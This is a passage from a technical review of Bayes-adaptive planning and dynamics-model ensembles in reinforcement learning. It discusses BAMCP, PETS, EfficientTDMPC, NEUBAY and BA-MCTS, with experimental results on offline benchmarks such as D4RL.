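BAMCP draws models only at the top of the search tree, a technique called *root sampling*. This avoids applying Bayes' rule at every node, which is slow for all but the simplest models. Suppose the search draws each of the three models from the belief update 1,000 times and simulates the same action. The transition in that example then occurs about 800, 400 and 100 times. Of the 1,300 simulations that reach the next node, 61.5% use model 1, 30.8% use model 2 and 7.7% use model 3. These shares are the posterior probabilities, although the program never calculated them. The supplement to *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* proves that this holds at every node.

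Like BAMCP, TS∞ keeps one model throughout a simulated path, but it scores a fixed sequence of actions. In BAMCP, the action at a node depends on the observations that led to it. All models that could have produced those observations share the same action values at that node, so the plan can respond to evidence even though the true model is unknown.

For large models, BAMCP saves more time by drawing only the transition probabilities that a simulation needs. In a maze with 264 states, this made it 35 times faster, and it scored 965, against 818 for the next best method in the comparison. On a simpler nine-state problem, it scored 388, only 3% more than the 377 that Strens had reported for posterior sampling.

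BAMCP converges to the best possible plan as the number of simulations grows, but Guez and colleagues have no bound on how many it needs. It needs the most when the choices are close in value. In one test, a known arm gave a reward of 0.5 and an unknown arm had an expected reward of 0.472, with rewards discounted by 5% per step. The unknown arm was slightly better because of what trying it might reveal, with a total value of 10.088 against 10.084. An averaging planner picks the known arm but loses very little value by doing so.

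The advantage over posterior sampling is larger when exploration risks large penalties. Guez and colleagues (2014) used records of 8,124 mushrooms, each with 22 visible features. The reward was 5 for eating an edible mushroom, −15 for eating a poisonous one, and 0 for ignoring a mushroom. BAMCP achieved a positive return over 150 steps without any initial data. Posterior sampling did worse with the same statistical model, so the difference came from the planning. The version of posterior sampling that kept each sampled model for many steps did even worse because it reacted more slowly to new evidence.

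A related simulation suggests why. Each task offered three arms, each with a 40% chance of a positive payoff but an average payoff of −0.8. Three payoffs drawn at random include at least one positive value 78% of the time. Posterior sampling therefore usually finds an arm that looks worth pulling, even when past tasks provide almost no information about the current one and the best decision is to skip the task.

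BAMCP needs a posterior to sample models from. The offline methods BA-MCTS and NEUBAY apply the Bayes-adaptive idea to neural networks trained on fixed datasets.

### When the prior is wrong

Both approaches depend on the prior, but they fail in different ways. Suppose again that one arm pays 0.5 and the other wins 90% of the time. The agent's prior for the second arm is as pessimistic as if it had seen eight losses and no wins, with an expected payoff of 0.1. Under this prior, trying the arm once lowers the expected immediate payoff by 0.4. Even if one pull revealed the true probability, the expected benefit would be only about 0.0001 for each later pull. A Bayes-adaptive agent therefore never tries the arm when fewer than about 4,000 pulls remain. This choice is optimal under its prior, but the agent earns an average of 0.4 less per pull than it would from the second arm.

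Posterior sampling has a 1 in 512 chance of drawing a winning probability above 0.5, so it takes about 500 pulls on average to try the arm and start correcting its mistake. This agrees with a result by Osband and colleagues for priors that don't match the real frequencies. PSRL's average regret per step still tends to zero as long as the true model belongs to a group with positive prior probability. However, the regret bound grows in inverse proportion to that probability, so a prior probability of one in a thousand makes the bound a thousand times larger.

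EUBRL can also get stuck on a suboptimal action. Ma and Lee construct a two-armed problem with a confidently wrong prior, in which the algorithm is likely to keep choosing the worse arm indefinitely. Low uncertainty removes its incentive to explore, even when its belief is wrong.

If the prior gives the true dynamics zero probability, data can't correct it. An ensemble comes close to this because it gives weight to only a few functions. Picking a member at random for each episode resembles PSRL, but the true and sampled models no longer have the same distribution, so the regret proof doesn't apply. If every member wrongly predicts that some action is useless, the agent won't try that action whichever member it samples, and retraining on data from other actions may never correct the mistake.

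## Controlled experiments comparing one model with several

The exact calculations and regret theorems don't apply directly to ensembles of neural networks. To find out whether planning works better with several networks than with one, researchers have to run both in the same planner and measure the return. A difference in return may not come from averaging alone, because several networks also take more computation, and training them together can improve other parts of the system. If each agent collects its own data, a slightly better model also leads to better behaviour and more useful data, so a small early advantage can grow.

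### How much an ensemble adds

Chua and colleagues tested the PETS planner with four kinds of model. Each model was either a single network or an ensemble, and its networks were either deterministic or probabilistic. Deterministic networks predicted a single next state, while probabilistic ones predicted a mean and a variance. The tasks were the cart-pole, two tasks with a seven-joint arm, and a simulated running robot. Probabilistic ensembles did best on every task except the cart-pole, and single deterministic networks did worst. How the planner moved the particles mattered much less than the kind of model, although moment matching was unreliable on the running robot.

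A single probabilistic network ranked above a deterministic ensemble overall. This result fits poorly with the view that the gains come from averaging over plausible dynamics models, because a single network provides only one. Each agent also learned from data it had collected itself, so the final returns depend on both planning quality and data quality.

Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, avoided the second problem by training every model on the same recordings. For each of five simulated tasks, they recorded 500 episodes using five snapshots of an agent taken during its training, with behaviour ranging from random to expert. They tuned a cross-entropy method planner on the true simulator and used it unchanged with every learned model. Each simulated trajectory stayed with one ensemble member, as in TS∞, and the planner averaged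 the rewards.

Using an ensemble of deterministic networks instead of a single one doubled the reward on ball-in-cup, in which a moving cup has to catch a ball on a string. The gain was at most 20% on the tasks with a cart-pole, a two-legged walker and a finger that spins a hinged object, which made no real difference to whether the robot completed the task. Probabilistic networks gained more from ensembling, and their ensembles clearly beat single networks on all four tasks except the cart-pole. Increasing the ensemble beyond five members helped little. On the fifth task, a humanoid with many joints, no model was good enough to plan with.

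The small gains probably have more to do with the data than with contact between objects. The recordings included expert behaviour, so the models were trained on the states that a good plan passes through. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what ensembles add when data are scarce. Contact can break the smoothness that makes certainty equivalence nearly optimal, but it doesn't explain the pattern by itself, because the finger also touches its object and a deterministic ensemble helped little there.

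Two features of the design may still have favoured ensembles. Lutter and colleagues chose the network settings by random search, which led to five-member ensembles for every task, and the single networks seem to have used the same settings. The planner's horizon of up to 125 steps also suited a perfect simulator, and a single learned network might have done better with a shorter one.

In *EfficientTDMPC*, Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding an ensemble to an existing agent, BMPC. BMPC belongs to a newer class of agents that compress each observation into a vector and predict how that vector changes. Its planner simulates three steps, and a value network estimates the return after that. The researchers replaced BMPC's single dynamics network with several "heads", which receive the same compressed observation and train on the same data but start from different random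 weights. They scored each version by the area under its learning curve, which is in effect its average return during training. On five simulated tasks, this score rose by 10% with two heads, 22% with four and 33% with eight.

Gains of this size are hard to detect with few training runs. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, 2026), the master's thesis on the same method, first compared learning curves on four tasks with six runs each, and the versions with more heads were not clearly better than the baseline. A later appendix compared the areas under the curves instead and found statistically significant gains that grew with the number of heads. Both analyses showed an effect in the same direction, so the gain is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

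None of these experiments gave the single model the extra computation that the ensemble used. Lutter and colleagues say that the advantage of ensembles might not hold under a fixed computing budget. The full EfficientTDMPC agent trains about as fast as BMPC (47 minutes per 100,000 decisions versus 45), but it saves time elsewhere by searching far fewer candidate plans when it updates its policy. Lu and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison in the pushing task described earlier, where one model with three times as many samples still did slightly worse than three models with a disagreement penalty.

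### Explanations other than averaging

An ensemble can help for reasons unrelated to averaging over plausible dynamics. Most of the simulators in these tests are deterministic, so they have no aleatoric uncertainty, yet a probabilistic network's variance output still helps. Lutter and colleagues suggest two reasons. The network can predict a high variance where it can't fit the data well, which lets it fit the rest more accurately. The lower limit on the variance also adds noise to every simulated trajectory, which makes it harder for the planner to exploit a narrow error in the model. These effects would explain why one probabilistic network could beat a deterministic ensemble in PETS.

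Changes to the training also removed much of the difference between model types. Lutter and colleagues trained some deterministic networks on several consecutive predictions at once, so that they learned from their own predicted states. Training on three to five steps worked best, and the finger and ball-in-cup tasks needed multi-step training for a high reward. With this change, deterministic ensembles matched or beat probabilistic ones trained on single steps. The probabilistic ensembles failed on ball-in-cup without random noise added to their inputs. Several combinations gave similar rewards. An ensemble therefore seems to be one of several ways to make a model harder to exploit, and its measured benefit depends on which of the others are already in use.

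Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?*, give a different explanation for methods that train a policy on simulated data. These methods learn a value function $V$, and a steep value function magnifies the model's errors. Suppose $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, a number called its *Lipschitz constant*. If the model predicts $\hat s'$ when the true next state is $s'$, the error in the training target is at most

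$$\gamma\,|V(\hat s')-V(s')|\;\le\;\gamma L\,\|\hat s'-s'\| .$$

With a prediction error of 0.1, the target can be off by almost 5 if $L=50$, but by less than 0.5 if $L=5$. Zheng and colleagues argue that an ensemble helps by reducing $L$. Its members predict different outcomes for the same state and action, and a value function trained on all these predictions becomes smoother where the models are uncertain.

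One experiment used MBPO, an algorithm that trains a policy on simulated transitions from an ensemble, to control a simulated humanoid. It compared single networks with ensembles of seven, testing deterministic and probabilistic versions of each over eight runs. The probabilistic ensemble gave the highest return by a clear margin. Its squared prediction error was about the same as that of a single deterministic network, but the value function trained with it was much smoother and had much smaller errors in its training targets.

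Zheng and colleagues then kept the single deterministic network and smoothed the value function directly. For each training state, their method looks for the nearby state where the predicted value differs most and penalises the difference. The method matched or beat the probabilistic ensemble on five simulated tasks. On the humanoid task, it reached the ensemble's final return with about 60% as much experience. On the two tasks where they measured training time, it took about three quarters as long as the ensemble. A cruder method, which limits the steepness of the value function everywhere, did little better than a plain single network on the three hardest tasks.

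The experiment shows that MBPO can get good results without an ensemble, but it doesn't establish that smoothing is all an ensemble contributes. To establish that, one would also want to add the same penalty to the ensemble and check that the ensemble no longer has any advantage over a single network. The main comparison doesn't include this combination. Zheng and colleagues also tuned the penalty's strength, which may have given the single network an advantage.

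The two explanations overlap. Averaging over the models includes averaging $V$ over their predicted next states, which flattens any peak narrower than the spread of those predictions. MoCA's formula does the same to a Gaussian-shaped bump. But an ensemble smooths mainly where its members disagree, whereas a general penalty also flattens parts of the value function that really are steep, such as the edge of a cliff. In a small test on an inverted pendulum, Zheng and colleagues found that a value function forced to be too smooth could no longer fit its training targets.

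Smoothing the value function can't explain the results of Chua and colleagues or of Lutter and colleagues, because their planners don't use a value function. It could explain much of the gain in EfficientTDMPC, where the reward and value networks train on the vectors predicted by every head. They are therefore trained to be accurate on several slightly different versions of the same state, which Evers mentions as a possible benefit. The gains of 10% to 33% therefore combine the effects of averaging during planning and training on more varied predictions.

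### One trained agent, two ways of planning

Evers isolated the effect of planning by taking a partly trained agent and changing only how it planned. The experiment covered four tasks, with 512 stored states for each. From every state, the same search procedure planned once with a single dynamics head and a single value network, and once with the average over four heads and two value networks. Evers then evaluated each plan under the single head, under the ensemble average, and by running three steps in the real simulator. Because the agent was the same in both cases, any difference between the plans could not come from the data or the training.

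Plans made with a single head had predicted returns far above those of the agent's own policy. In the simulator they did much worse than predicted, and often worse than the policy. Plans made with the average had lower predicted returns but mostly improved on the policy. This is the pattern to expect from model exploitation, and it is the most direct evidence in these experiments that averaging reduces it.

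The test has three weaknesses:

- After the three real steps, the learned value networks supply the rest of the score. The ensemble's plans were optimised with the same pair of value networks, so an error that both share would count in their favour.
- The single-head planner also used only one value network, so the test can't separate averaging over dynamics from averaging over values.
- The reward and value networks had trained with all four heads. In an ordinary agent with one dynamics network, they would have adapted to that network's particular errors, so such an agent might exploit its model less than the single head did here.

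Averaging doesn't remove exploitation either. Lutter and colleagues compared predicted with actual rewards and concluded that ensembles aren't enough to prevent it. Planners with learned models often overestimated the reward, which rarely happened with the true simulator. On ball-in-cup, the planner sometimes chose actions to push the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model simulated the collision correctly for ordinary action sequences, but the search found an unusual one for which it didn't. For the humanoid, the planner found actions that made the body float in mid-air, and it overestimated the reward at almost every step.

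### Lower prediction error, worse plans

Averaging usually lowers prediction error, but in the experiments of Lutter and colleagues, that error was a poor guide to how well a model worked for planning. When they trained networks on longer sequences, the error kept falling, but beyond a certain length the reward on the finger and ball-in-cup tasks fell too. On ball-in-cup, only a model with coarse time steps earned a high reward, although its error was ten times that of models with finer steps. This makes sense because planning for this task requires a model in which the ball can't pass through the cup, but not one that predicts exactly where the ball goes after it bounces off the rim.

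Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, reports a case in which an ensemble predicted better than a single network and planned much worse. A simulated robot has to reach a goal in a ten-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It measures distances with a 32-beam laser scanner but doesn't observe how the obstacles are moving. All the models trained on the same 200 episodes, and the same planner used each of them, with 50 candidate sequences of ten steps. The results cover 200 test episodes per model:

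| Model | Squared error after 10 steps | Episodes with a collision | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with a compressed state | 0.720 | 12% | −1.97 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.898 | 38% | −4.49 |
| Physics formula with a learned correction | 1.176 | 18% | −2.54 |
| Purely learned network | 1.470 | 14% | −2.15 |

The table shows that the ensemble did significantly worse than the purely learned network, which contradicts the abstract's description of planning with all four models as statistically equivalent. The equivalence tests cover only the three single models, whose average returns differ by less than one point. The ensemble consists of three copies of the physics-based model trained from different starting points, so the closest comparison is with the single physics-based model, which had a collision rate of 18%.

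An error that affects all candidate plans equally doesn't change the planner's choice, and Wang argues convincingly that hidden variables, such as the motion of the obstacles, cause mostly errors of this kind. With 16 times as much training data, the purely learned network's squared error fell from 3.42 to 1.01, but its return hardly changed. In a pendulum task with hidden friction, one model had an eighth of another's error but planned no better. Wang's argument explains why a more accurate model may not help, but it doesn't explain why the ensemble collided more than twice as often as its own members.

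The way the planner used the ensemble may partly explain the ensemble's large disadvantage. Wang's ensemble predicts the mean of its members' states, as in the "expectation only" method described earlier, so the planner never averaged returns. The mean may also be a position that no member predicts. When Wang trained policies inside the models instead of planning with them, the disadvantage disappeared, and the average returns for all four models were within 0.4 of each other.

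It is also unclear what the collision rates measure. The planner's basic objective penalizes distance to the goal and, slightly, effort, but not hitting obstacles, so even a perfect model wouldn't make it avoid them. Differences in collision rates then depend on which route the planner happens to choose with each model.

The separate runs may not have been fully independent, because their results vary less than expected. In four runs of 50 episodes, the ensemble's collision rates were 36%, 40%, 38% and 38%, although chance alone should make such rates vary with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The other three models' rates are just as close together. Even if the 200 episodes carried only as much information as 50, the gap between 18% and 38% would be more than two standard errors, so it is unlikely to be pure chance.

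Wang's experiment is therefore a good warning against choosing a model by its prediction error, but weak evidence against averaging returns over models. It was also a small test, with only three members and a ten-step horizon, though more members might not have helped much. The ensemble's squared error was 76% of the single physics-based model's, which by the formula given earlier implies a correlation of about 0.65 between the members' errors. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would only have reduced the squared error to about 65% of the single model's.

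### Penalising disagreement about states or about returns

Wang also tested a disagreement penalty, which adds to a plan's cost in proportion to how much the models' predicted states differ along the way. Collisions ended 26% of episodes without the penalty, 30% with a penalty weight of 1, and 34% with a weight of 5. Other cost terms worked far better at a weight of 5. The collision rate fell to 1% with a term based on the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle, 11% with one based on the predicted time to a collision, and 14% with one computed by a small network trained on past collisions.

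The rise from 26% to 34% is less certain than the benefit of the other terms. For two independent samples of 200 episodes, it would be about 1.8 standard errors. Wang used the same starting positions and layouts for every penalty, which could make the comparison more precise, but the reported significance test compares the disagreement penalty with the collision network, not with the planner without a penalty. The 26% starting rate also doesn't match any of the four models in the earlier comparison. The results suggest that the penalty failed to reduce collisions and may have increased them.

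Wang found that disagreement was almost unrelated to danger in this task. Its correlation with how close an obstacle was came to 0.11 overall and was slightly negative near moving obstacles. The models disagreed most in open areas, so the penalty could push the robot from there into narrow gaps. The obstacles' unobserved velocities contribute to this failure. If a model has no information about a velocity, the effect of that velocity looks like random noise, and members that have all learned the same average behaviour won't disagree about it. Wang limits the conclusion to tasks with hidden variables and sudden failures, and expects disagreement penalties to work better where the whole state is visible and the dynamics are smooth.

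A penalty on disagreement about states can also mislead a planner when nothing is hidden. Suppose two models place the robot half a metre apart in the middle of an empty floor, where neither predicts a collision. Next to a wall, they may differ by only two centimetres, but one predicts a collision and the other doesn't. The penalty would favour the plan next to the wall. If the cost includes collisions, averaging the returns would take the predicted collision into account, and the half-metre disagreement would have no effect.

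The penalty in EfficientTDMPC uses disagreement about returns. For each plan, Evers and colleagues compute one estimate of the return for every pair of a dynamics head and a value network, and score the plan by

$$J=\hat Q-\beta\,\hat\sigma .$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the average of these estimates, $\hat\sigma$ is the standard error of that average, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Four heads and two value networks give eight estimates, so the default of $\beta=10$ subtracts about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the individual estimates. This is a much stronger correction than averaging alone ($\beta=0$).

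Evers and colleagues compared a penalty weight of $\beta=10$ with no penalty ($\beta=0$) on eight tasks. The penalty helped only on tasks in which an episode can end early, for example because a humanoid falls over. On a humanoid walking task, $\beta=10$ worked best among the values tried, and $\beta=30$ was still better than no penalty. The robot receives no more reward after a fall, so overrating a risky action is probably more harmful there than in a task where the robot can recover. Evers and colleagues inferred from these eight tasks that the penalty helps when episodes can end early, and they haven't yet shown that this holds on other benchmarks.

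The agent applies the penalty only when it replans from stored states and trains its policy to imitate the new plans, not when it chooses actions to execute. According to the thesis by Evers, extending the penalty to executed actions brought no further gain. When an executed plan turns out worse than predicted, the agent records what happened and can correct the model. It never executes the plans it makes from stored states, so an overrated one may go uncorrected and still shape the policy. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings faces this problem with every plan it makes.

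## Benchmarks with a fixed set of past data

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can't collect more during training. The final policy can therefore still depend on model errors that the optimiser exploited, which makes offline learning an especially strict test of planning with limited data.

The data are usually limited in variety rather than in number. D4RL, the most widely used benchmark, includes twelve locomotion datasets with roughly 100,000 to 2 million transitions each. They cover three simulated robots: halfcheetah (a two-legged runner), hopper (which has one leg) and walker2d (which has two). Each robot has four datasets:

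- *Random* comes from a policy that acts at random.
- *Medium* comes from a single policy of middling skill.
- *Medium-replay* contains everything an agent recorded while it trained to that level.
- *Medium-expert* mixes the middling policy's behaviour with an expert's.

On the normalised scale, a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100. Scores can exceed 100 because the experts aren't optimal.

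### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Two methods from 2020 set the pattern for offline learning with a dynamics model: MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, and MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues. Both train a policy on experience simulated by an ensemble and penalise it for relying on uncertain predictions. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, describe how the two differ. MOPO subtracts a penalty from every predicted reward $\hat r$:

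$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,U(s,a).$$

Here $U$ measures the uncertainty and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. MOPO bases $U$ on the noise its networks predict (aleatoric uncertainty), while several later methods use the ensemble's disagreement. MOPO's rollouts usually last one to five steps, and a value function estimates the return after that. MOReL instead ends a rollout with a large penalty as soon as disagreement exceeds a threshold. This removes the need for value estimates in uncertain regions, which allows rollouts of up to 500 steps.

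In the earlier example with three equally likely models, plan B returned 4 in every model, while plan C averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 5.7 between models. If the planner penalizes disagreement by subtracting $\lambda$ times the standard deviation from the average return, it chooses B once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.18. This is reasonable if a bad outcome is unacceptable, but the penalty also lowers a plan's score for unusually high returns. A plan that returned 4, 4 and 13 would be at least as good as B in every model, yet the planner would choose B over it for any $\lambda$ above 0.71.

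### Policies that adapt after deployment

An offline agent can observe the world only after training. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that training should prepare the policy to use these observations. In one of their examples, an agent must leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. An image shows which one, but the agent learned to read such images from a small dataset and sometimes misreads them. Trying a locked door leaves the agent where it was, so if it misreads the image, a policy that always picks the most likely door will try the same locked door forever.

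Suppose the agent gives the four doors probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The fixed policy gets out 60% of the time. A policy that remembers its failures always gets out, after 1.7 attempts on average. Choosing doors at random without memory also works eventually, but it takes 3.4 attempts on average, even with the best probabilities for choosing each door. Pessimism doesn't help, because it still leads to a fixed choice of door.

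In another example, the recordings mostly show driving on main roads, with only a few trips through shorter side streets. A pessimistic policy stays on the main roads, while an adaptive one tries a side street and turns back if it runs into trouble. The adaptive strategy is good only where turning back is possible.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest average return over the posterior generally depends on the history of the current episode, and that in some problems the best memoryless policy does far worse. The theorem doesn't show how common such problems are. The optimal policy needs only a summary of the history: each model's current probability divided by its probability at the start of the episode. In the earlier belief update, the three models' probabilities went from one third each to 0.615, 0.308 and 0.077, so these ratios would be 1.85, 0.92 and 0.23.

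The practical algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues represents uncertainty with an ensemble of value functions instead of dynamics models. It keeps some pessimism by training each value function on the lowest of several estimates. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the argument for adaptation to policies that will continue to learn after deployment. If offline training gives an untested action almost no probability, the agent may never try it, even if it is good. Theirs is a position paper with no new experiment, and they accept that an adaptive policy can still be designed to avoid risk.

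### NEUBAY, an average without a penalty

NEUBAY, the algorithm of Ni and colleagues, optimises the average return over an ensemble without any disagreement penalty. It works as follows:

1. Train 128 networks on the recordings and keep the 100 with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions.
2. Pick a random point in a recorded trajectory and give the policy the whole history up to that point.
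3. Pick one of the 100 models and let the policy act in it. Stop when the episode ends or when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest value found anywhere in the dataset.
4. Train the policy and its value networks on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps, then return to step 2.

In NEUBAY, each rollout stays with one model, as in TS∞, the version of trajectory sampling that never switches models. The policy isn't given the model's identity, but its memory can span an entire episode of 1,000 steps, so it can learn to infer the model from what happens in the rollout. This makes NEUBAY an approximate solution to the Bayes-adaptive problem.

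Step 3 ends the rollout without a penalty, and the value networks estimate the return from there. Starting from history $h_t$, the training target after $H$ simulated steps is approximately

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_{t+j+1}+\gamma^H Q(h_{t+H},a_{t+H}).$$

The last term is the most likely to be too high, because the value networks may have little data about the state where the rollout ends. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error there is discounted to 95% of its size over five steps, 53% over 64 and 8% over 256. Errors also build up, because later targets use the same value networks. If every update added an error of 1 at the end of the rollout, the total error at the start would settle at about 19 with five-step rollouts, 1.1 with 64 steps and 0.08 with 256. Long rollouts therefore reduce overestimation, provided the model's predictions stay reasonable for that long.

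To keep predictions reasonable, NEUBAY uses *layer normalisation*, which rescales a network's hidden values to a fixed overall size. This limits how far one prediction can move the state, so the distance from the start grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. The predictions can still be wrong, but a small error doesn't grow into an absurd state. Without layer normalisation, prediction errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests. With it and the cut-off in step 3, three quarters of the rollouts in a task stopped within a number of steps that ranged from 64 to 512 across most tasks.

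### A bandit with one untested arm

Ni and colleagues first tested the idea on two slot-machine arms. The dataset contained 1,000 pulls of an arm that wins half the time and none of the other arm. The ensemble's members disagreed about ten times as much about the untested arm as about the known one. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent always pulled the known arm. Without a penalty, it tried the untested arm for a while and then settled on whichever seemed better.

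The untested arms had winning probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. The agent without a penalty earned slightly less when the untested arm was worse and much more when it was better. Over 100 pulls, trying the worst arm ten times reduces total reward by about 5, while switching to the best one can increase it by up to 49. Adaptation has an advantage in this setting because a bad pull does no lasting damage and there are no long rollouts in which errors could build up.

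### Benchmark results

Ni and colleagues then ran NEUBAY on 33 datasets from four benchmarks. NeoRL uses nearly the same three robots as D4RL locomotion, but its data contain less varied behaviour. In Adroit, a robotic arm with 28 degrees of freedom handles objects. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must cross a maze and receives a reward only at the goal.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best model-based rival |
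|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

All the competing methods in the last column use some form of pessimism. VIPO is the best of them on both locomotion benchmarks, but its entire lead over NEUBAY on D4RL comes from the hopper-medium dataset, where VIPO scored 107.7 and NEUBAY 54.2. On the other eleven datasets, NEUBAY averaged 82.5 and VIPO 81.4. NEUBAY had the highest mean score of any method on 7 of the 33 datasets, although only three of these wins were statistically significant.

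NEUBAY's performance depends on the kind of data more than these averages suggest. Ni and colleagues sorted the datasets by the quality and variety of the recorded behaviour. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor behaviour and on 5 of 7 with better and reasonably varied behaviour. On datasets with better but narrow behaviour, it was among the best on only 3 of 15 and clearly fell short on 10. They attribute these weaker results to the ensemble modelling the posterior badly when the data cover only a small part of the possible states.

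When the data are few but the demonstrator is good, imitation can work much better than NEUBAY's averaging over 100 models. The human demonstrations for Adroit's pen task are among the smallest datasets, with only 5,000 to 10,000 transitions. On these, NEUBAY scored 20.8, while copying the demonstrators' actions scored 71.0. On a much larger dataset for the same task, which mixes the demonstrations with the behaviour of a policy trained to imitate them, NEUBAY scored 91.3 and copying scored 51.9.

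AntMaze combines narrow data with a reward the agent almost never sees. In the failed runs, the robot often stayed near its starting corner or kept walking into nearby walls. The difficulty seems to lie in exploring the maze and modelling contact with the walls. If none of the models is accurate, no method of combining their predictions can remove this difficulty.

### Changing one part of NEUBAY at a time

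Ni and colleagues also varied the number of models, the penalty, the cut-off and the memory, mostly keeping the other settings fixed. A penalty weight of 1 subtracts 1 from the reward when disagreement equals its average in the dataset. The AntMaze column excludes the two datasets from the largest maze, where NEUBAY scored almost zero.

| Version | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
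| Standard (100 models, no penalty) | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| 20 models | 71.6 | 60.3 | 33.2 |
| 5 models | 65.9 | 59.8 | 28.8 |
| Penalty weight 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 5.0 |
| Penalty weight 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| Penalty weight 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 12.0 |
| Cut-off at the 99th percentile of disagreement | 45.1 | 36.3 | 38.4 |
| Cut-off at the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 | 32.7 |
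| No memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 1.3 |

On D4RL locomotion, a small penalty has large effects on individual datasets, but they roughly cancel out in the average. A weight of 0.2 raised the score on hopper-medium from 54.2 to 105.8 and lowered it on walker2d-medium from 106.4 to 77.9. Without hopper-medium, the same penalty reduces the average from 82.5 to 78.1. Hopper-medium and walker2d-medium both came from policies of middling skill, so the type of dataset alone doesn't determine whether a penalty will help.

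NEUBAY benefited from using 100 models, whereas Lutter and colleagues found little gain beyond five. Their controller replanned at every step and had data on expert behaviour, while NEUBAY has to train a complete policy in advance. Small ensembles can also miss rare dangers. In the earlier cliff example, a plan based on five models went over the edge one time in six, compared with one time in 101 with 100 models.

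More models also make the cut-off more reliable. If the models' predictions follow a Gaussian distribution, an estimate of their spread has a typical error of about 35% with five models and about 7% with 100. The comparison of ensemble sizes can't separate this benefit from the benefit of a better average.

### BA-MCTS, with weights, search and a penalty

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach to the same problem. Their algorithm, BA-MCTS, gives every ensemble member a weight $b_i$ and updates it after each transition:

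$$b_i'\propto b_i\,P_i(s'\mid s,a)\,R_i(r\mid s,a),$$

where $P_i$ and $R_i$ are the probabilities that member $i$ gave to the observed next state and reward. All members start with equal weights. If two members predict 1.0 and 1.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, then observing 1.0 favours the first by a factor of 7.4. Five such observations favour it by a factor of about 22,000. The weights can therefore settle quickly on one member, even if it is merely the least wrong. On one recorded hopper trajectory, the member with the most weight kept changing, which suggests that none of them was accurate throughout.

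The weights also keep simulated rollouts consistent. BA-MCTS draws each next state from the weighted mixture of all members, then updates the weights using that simulated state. Without the update, this would be like switching models at every step. In the earlier drift example, where one model predicts +1 per step and the other −1, the first simulated step would put all the weight on one model, and the rest of the rollout would follow that model, as under TS∞.

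A tree search then looks for better actions. Earlier Bayes-adaptive searches such as BAMCP could try every action from a short list, but a robot's motors can take infinitely many settings. BA-MCTS therefore uses *progressive widening*, which adds new actions at a state only as the number of visits to it grows. With the square-root rule the researchers often used, a search of 50 simulations considers only about seven actions at the starting state. The same rule limits the number of next states. That limit changes how often each state appears, so BAMCP's shortcut of sampling models only at the top of the tree no longer gives the right beliefs. Instead, BA-MCTS updates the weights whenever it adds a state. It uses the search results to train a policy, which then runs without search.

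BA-MCTS also includes a penalty:

$$\tilde r=r-\lambda\,\mathrm{std}_i\Big[r_i+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,Q(s'_i,a')\Big].$$

Like the penalty in EfficientTDMPC, it depends on how much the predicted returns differ, not the predicted states.

Chen and colleagues prove that the search converges to the best value in the penalised problem, apart from an error caused by the learned value function. But the guaranteed rate is extremely slow. For a search of depth $d$ with $E$ simulations, the rates in their proof combine to $E^{-1/(10d)}$. At depth five, halving the error would take about $10^{15}$ times as many simulations. The theorem therefore gives little reason to trust a search of 50 simulations, and the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

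### What the weights and the search add

BA-MCTS averaged 80.25 on the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, almost the same as NEUBAY's 80.1. Chen and colleagues call the BA-MCTS result state of the art, but the comparison by Ni and colleagues includes four methods with higher published averages, including VIPO at 83.6. The strongest rival that Chen and colleagues ran themselves was MOBILE, which averaged 76.5. The scores in MOBILE's own paper average 80.0, only about 0.25 below BA-MCTS.

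Chen and colleagues tested the weights by comparing the ensemble's rollouts with the real simulator's response to the same actions. The weighted ensemble had a lower overall error than an equally weighted one on 10 of 12 datasets. Predicted rewards improved the most. Errors in the predicted states fell on only 8 datasets, and for halfcheetah the overall error changed by less than 4% either way.

This result has two possible explanations. The weights at the start of a rollout reflect real transitions from the recording, so they may favour the members that best fit the current situation. Later updates use only simulated transitions, which contain no new information about the real robot. But these updates keep the rollout with one member, while the equally weighted version picks a new one at each step. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from staying with one member, which NEUBAY does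 without weights.

For a more controlled comparison, Chen and colleagues added the parts of BA-MCTS one at a time to an existing algorithm called Optimized. They used Optimized's own penalty, so the scores are lower than in the main comparison. Optimized averaged 65.2. Adding the weights raised the average to 71.1, and adding the search raised it to 74.5. A version that trains the policy to directly imitate the search results averaged 74.6. Optimized's score comes from its original publication rather than a new run, so differences in training may account for part of the first gain.

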